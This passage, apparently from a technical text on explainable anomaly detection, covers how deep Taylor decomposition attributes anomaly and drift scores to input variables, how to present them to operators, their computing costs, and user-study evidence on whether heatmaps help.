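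Where one template dominates in the pixel detector, the relevances can't move beyond the limit, so a larger shift would indicate an error in the code or a switch between templates. The deep detector has no such limit, and the classifier results suggest that its heatmaps will move a long way. Researchers should repeat the attack against smoothed heatmaps with an adversary who knows about the smoothing, since a defence that works only while it is secret would give an operator false confidence.

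## Turning the attribution into something an operator can use

Suppose the three variables in the earlier example are a pump's temperature, vibration and pressure, each in standard deviations. The two templates are normal readings when the pump idles, $(0,0,0)$, and when it runs under load, $(4,0,0)$. Readings of $(1, 3, 0.5)$ give a score of 5.80, which triggers the alarm if the threshold is 4. The operator then needs a screen that shows that vibration contributed most to the score.

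### Computing cost and storage

For a kernel score, the amount of computation is proportional to the number of templates times the number of variables, because the program squares one difference for each pair. With 1,000 templates and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 150 million squared differences. The templates take up about 600 megabytes at four bytes per value.

Using patches reduces storage more than computation. Kauffmann and colleagues cut each CIFAR-10 image into 625 patches of 147 values. A thousand templates of that size fit into 0.6 megabytes, but comparing every patch with every template still takes 92 million squared differences per image.

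Explaining a deep monitor's score requires one backward pass, which usually takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice. The backward pass uses the activations of every layer, but the program can rerun the network when an alarm sounds instead of storing them for every input. If 1% of inputs raise an alarm, explanations add a few percent to the total computation. The monitor's own parameters can also take up a lot of memory. The inverse covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis score on 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries, or 67 megabytes.

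To reproduce an explanation months later, an engineer also needs a log of the input, the threshold, and the versions of the network, templates and propagation rules.

### Why the score is higher than normal

DTD divides the whole score, including the part that normal inputs share, but the operator wants to know why it exceeded the threshold. A simple correction is to explain a set of held-back normal inputs, average each variable's relevance over them, and subtract that average:

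$$E_i = R_i - \bar R_i$$

The normal averages in this table are invented.

| Reading | Value | Relevance | Average on normal data | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 1 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Vibration | 3 | 4.47 | 0.50 | 3.97 |
| Pressure | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The pump's temperature accounts for 11% of the distributed relevance but 2% of the excess, because it contributes about as much to this score as it does on an ordinary day.

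The excesses are measured from the normal average, not the threshold, so they add up to 4.08 even though the score is only 1.80 above the threshold. There is no unique way to divide the 1.80. To find out whether vibration alone keeps the alarm on, the engineer can set it to 0 and score the input again. The score falls to 1.30, well below the threshold. Setting temperature and pressure to 0 instead leaves the score at 5.19.

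The correction can help a lot when ordinary variation dominates the score. In the earlier wooden board example, the hole got only 2.5% of the relevance because every pixel of sound wood received 50. If every pixel also averages 50 on sound boards, the hole accounts for all the relevance above that average.

That result depends on several assumptions:

- The held-back inputs represent normal operation at the time of the alarm. A pump under load needs averages from other times under load, since an average over both states may describe neither.
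- Each variable means the same thing in every input. Sensor channels satisfy this, and so do photographs from a fixed camera. If the product shifts by a few pixels, its edges will show up as excess.
- Normal relevance stays close to its average. If vibration often reaches a relevance of 4 when the pump starts, an excess of 3.97 is unremarkable.

Showing the 99th percentile of normal relevance beside the average would deal with the start-up problem. But with 150,528 variables, about 1,500 would exceed their own 99th percentile in an ordinary image.

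Subtracting the average heatmap also can't repair a deep network's heatmap that has collapsed to a fixed pattern, because the average has the same pattern and the excess is only a dimmer copy of it.

### What to put on the screen

The operator should see units they can act on. For the pump, these are the sensor channels. For a colour photograph, the program can add up the attributions of each pixel's three colour values, then those of the pixels in each region or component. It has to sum the normal averages over the same groups. A frequency view suits faults that spread over the whole image. For text, whole words are easier to read than the fragments that language models process. Kauffmann and colleagues' detector worked with word stems, so its top-ranked term for the sarcastic comment was "fantast". They listed relevant words that were in the comment separately from those that were missing,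 so that an operator wouldn't search the comment for a word that isn't there.

Relevance from a squared distance is never negative, but an excess can be, and so can relevance from a Mahalanobis score or a deep network. The heatmap can show both signs by using one colour for positive values and another for negative values. If the negative values were hidden, the positive ones would appear to add up to more than the score. The colour scale should also stay the same across inputs, because if the program scales each heatmap to its own maximum, a normal image looks as alarming as an abnormal one.

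Relevance that belongs to no variable needs a line of its own. For the pump, this is 0.66 of the 5.80.

The screen should also display the actual values, because squaring removes the direction of a difference. "Vibration 3, nearest normal example 0" is more useful than "vibration 4.47". *PARs* reports a small survey that supports this, in which 30 regular users of anomaly detectors ranked forms of explanation, assuming all were accurate. Twenty-four preferred rules that state a condition on the suspicious variable. These rules had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 4.1 for SHAP scores. The survey did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

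The nearest template gives the operator something to compare the input with. *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) draws on psychology to argue that people classify new objects by comparing them with remembered ones, and understand explanations better when they contrast what happened with an alternative. For DTD, the natural template to show is the one with the largest share $p_j$, along with that share. For the pump, the idle template has 98%, so one example is enough. For the bright image with few edges, two templates have 50% each, so the operator should see both. If a detector averages over thousands of templates, no single example represents its comparison. Templates are often real training data, so showing one from a medical monitor could reveal a patient's record.

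A caption can prevent some misreadings. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) includes an AI-written caption for a heatmap of a circuit board. According to the caption, the colours mark where the anomaly is, but not why it occurred or what type of defect it is. For DTD, even the claim about location is too strong, because the heatmap marks what raised the score.

### When a stream of inputs changes

A gradual change may never push any single input over the threshold. To detect it, an engineer can compare a batch of recent inputs with an older batch. One measure of the difference is the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the smallest total distance the points of one batch must move to match the points of the other.

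Naumann, Kauffmann and Montavon (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances Made Explainable*, attribute this distance to the variables. They first find the cheapest matching, in which $\gamma_{kl}$ is the fraction of the data that moves from old point $x_k$ to new point $y_l$. Then they hold the matching fixed, rewrite the distance as a two-layer network and propagate relevance back through it. For squared Euclidean costs, this gives

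$$W = \Big(\sum_{kl} \gamma_{kl} \|x_k - y_l\|^2\Big)^{1/2}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{kl} \gamma_{kl}\,(x_{ki} - y_{li})^2$$

The relevances add up to $W$. Suppose the pump's old readings of temperature and vibration are $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the new ones are $(1,-3)$ and $(1,3)$. The optimal matching changes temperature by 1 and vibration by 2 for each point, so the distance $W$ is $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$. Temperature receives a relevance of 0.45 and vibration 1.79. A comparison of averages would miss the change in vibration, because its mean is still 0.

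Holding the matching fixed is an approximation, much like treating the templates' shares as constant. To test it, Naumann and colleagues kept or removed the highest-ranked variables and recomputed the distance, for five versions of it on six datasets. Their method was best or tied for best, to two decimal places, in 29 of the 30 cases. Removing each variable in turn and recomputing the distance often did almost as well, but took about 10 to 94 times as long.

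They also tested whether the method recovers real changes. They took sensor readings from two times of day, hid which readings came from the same day, and compared the attribution with the true change in each variable. For air-quality readings six hours apart, the attribution had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true change, while a comparison of averages scored 0.91. For household appliance data, the scores were 0.81 and 0.54. For household electricity data, the method scored only 0.88, below the 0.94 from giving every variable the same relevance. A version that matched every old point equally with every new point scored 0.98 on the same data, so the choice of distance matters as much as the attribution.

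The method can also describe a change in terms of directions in a network's feature space. One direction accounted for 26% of the distance between two collections of face photographs, CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild. It mainly reflected the smaller number of young women in Labeled Faces in the Wild. Other directions corresponded to glasses, tennis equipment and photographs of more than one person. Naumann and colleagues note that a classifier trained on single faces could fail on photographs of several people.

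The attribution explains the distance between two batches, not the process that changed the data. It has also varied more between random samples when there were few data points relative to the number of variables. An engineer should therefore also explain the distance between two older batches. Chance differences make that distance larger than zero, and the resulting relevances provide a baseline for those of the new batch.

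### Do attributions help people?

No published trial appears to have given operators DTD attributions of anomaly scores. The evidence comes from other explanation methods and from simulated highlights.

The most encouraging result is from a Siemens factory, where Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score and a picture of a faultless board, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of deviations from a faultless product. In a second trial, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with or without a heatmap. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on normal images and accuracy on abnormal ones.

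| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Neither group took longer with the heatmap. The workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones. The radiologists improved because they followed more of the correct predictions, but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones, possibly because they had nothing to compare a highlighted spot with, while the workers could check it against a faultless board. The circuit-board model was also more accurate. In both trials, 14% of the images were abnormal, which is more than these experts usually see.

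A highlight in the wrong place can be worse than no highlight. Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, asked people to find faults in pictures of chocolate moulds. The researchers simulated the AI and its highlights to control when they were wrong. In the second of two experiments, with 30 participants, a highlight on the fault reduced errors from 32.7% to 1.9%. When the AI correctly reported a fault but the highlight was elsewhere, errors rose from 29.3% to 54.1%. Eye tracking suggests this was because participants looked at the real fault less often, in 53.6% of trials with a misplaced highlight compared with 74.9% without one.

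By these figures, highlights reduce missed faults overall as long as fewer than about 55% of them are misplaced, assuming people's trust in them stays the same. Even then, they can be dangerous if the misplaced ones all fall on one type of fault. A faithful heatmap of a flawed detector affects the operator in the same way as a misplaced highlight, and an adversary can produce one deliberately.

Other trials found little or no benefit. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) asked domain experts to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. SHAP explanations made no significant difference to their performance, and the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) compared attributions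 with a placebo explanation. The attributions helped only marginally, and in some cases people made worse decisions with them.

The way a system presents its guidance may explain some of the disagreement. *ContextBuddy* (2025) directed people to the relevant features of network intrusion alerts. Their accuracy was 86.5% when the guidance came all at once, but 65.4% both without guidance and when it came step by step. The percentages are consistent with only 13 participants judging four alerts per condition. Participants also always saw the step-by-step version last. The largest improvement was on false alarms, of which participants recognised 53.8% when the guidance came all at once and none in the other two conditions.

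People's opinions of an explanation are a poor substitute for such measurements. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants judged explanations of product defects. In 3.1% to 18.4% of responses, depending on the system, participants rated an explanation as helpful when it had led them to the wrong verdict. Expert opinion also varies. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), four specialists in car warranty claims said that coloured attributions showed them what to examine first. But the security experts interviewed by Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues for *SoK* (2023) found existing explanation methods very hard to use.

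There is less evidence on whether attributions help people notice unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports randomised experiments on people making decisions with AI assistance. The results differed clearly between ordinary and out-of-distribution inputs, so we can't predict from a trial on ordinary inputs alone how well an explanation will work during an OOD alarm. A direct test of DTD would give every operator the score and the nearest template. One group would also see the DTD heatmap, and another would see a heatmap from a different image as a placebo.
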